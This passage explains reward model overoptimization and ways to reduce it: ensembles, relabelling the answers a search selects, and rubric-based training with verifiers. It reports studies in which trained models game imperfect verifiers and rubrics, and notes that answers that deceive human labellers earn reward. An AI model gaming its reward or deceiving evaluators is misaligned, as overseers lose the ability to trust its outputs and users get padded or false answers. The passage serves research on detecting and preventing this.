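Several reward models can fit the same comparisons and disagree about other answers, so developers can treat disagreement as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They then optimized against one of three combined scores: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Using the lowest score gives some protection as long as at least one of the five models doesn't overrate the answer. The researchers also ran tests with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between people.

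With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, even with the reversed labels. The average did when labels were reversed. Compared with a typical single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and by up to about 75% with the reversed ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

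An ensemble of reward models can't correct an error that all its members share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining, rather than only during the later training on comparisons. Even then, the language model learned several behaviors that every member wrongly rewarded.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging can help. If J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

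σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab also prove that if the errors have sufficiently light tails, picking the best of n answers overstates the chosen answer's quality on average by at most √(2v log n), apart from a constant for each prompt, where v limits the spread of the average error. For normal errors, v is the variance of that average. At n = 1,000, this limit is 3.7σ for one model, 2.9σ for five and 2.6σ for an unlimited number.

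We can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. If we add any function h to the true quality and subtract h from every model's error, all the scores stay the same. This h plays the same role as the g that was zero at every anchor. Labelling the answers on which the models disagree, as with the moved coin, helps only with errors they don't share. To detect a shared error, we need an outside measure of quality. Afrin and Shihab warn that a single noisy measure makes the models appear to share an error even when they don't, and recommend two measures with independent errors, such as an exact test and a separate judge.

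### Labels for the optimized answers

People can provide an outside measure by judging the answers the search chose. In the best-of-n example, ten random answers have only a 1% chance of including an overrated one. But if a search over 1,000 answers is run ten times, the ten chosen answers almost certainly include at least one. The search concentrates the reward model's errors, so a label on a chosen answer is much more informative than a label on a random one.

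Gao and colleagues estimate, but do not test, the benefit of training a new reward model after each of k rounds of reinforcement learning. They assume that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the values of d add up. Under these assumptions, replacing one long run with k shorter ones that cover the same total distance raises the gold score by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds raise the final gain from about 5 to about 12. The formula must break down when the rounds become very short, and new labels don't reduce the ordinary exaggeration caused by independent errors.

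This remedy also needs people who can recognize a bad answer. If an answer deceives them, their new labels reward the deception. The experiments with gold models leave out this source of error because the gold labels are correct by definition.

### Training with rubrics

Developers have increasingly replaced a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A medical rubric might require an answer to name a drug and its dose. Another language model, the verifier, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but the reward can still differ from the answer's quality because the verifier makes mistakes or the rubric leaves something out.

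Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested both problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as a reference panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

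| | Weak verifier, start to end of training | Strong verifier, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong verifier, the share showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. A better verifier can therefore delay the peak until after training ends, as the relaxed view predicts.

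The two verifiers made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Some involved criteria with several parts, such as crediting an answer that named the drug but not the dose. In other cases, the verifier credited a claim the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point.

The strong verifier did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics to compare answers from before and after medical training, it favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel favoured the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. The trained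 model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

This is the clearest recent evidence that a language model can improve on its anchors' stated criteria while getting worse overall. But the panel consists of language models, which may share errors with the verifiers, and the researchers trained only one model for each configuration. They also didn't change the balance of the rubrics to test whether it caused the decline.

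They found a way to detect the peak without the panel. They gave the model the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the model was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, while the verifier's reward kept rising almost to the end. But because the gap depends on the rubric, it can't be expected to reveal what the rubric omits.

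In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study when hacking begins by giving a judge known biases, so they can see when the reward and the intended quality diverge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the language model doesn't keep optimizing the same list. This may make individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs rubrics before training, which could add a penalty for false claims or padding if the repair process shows that one is needed.
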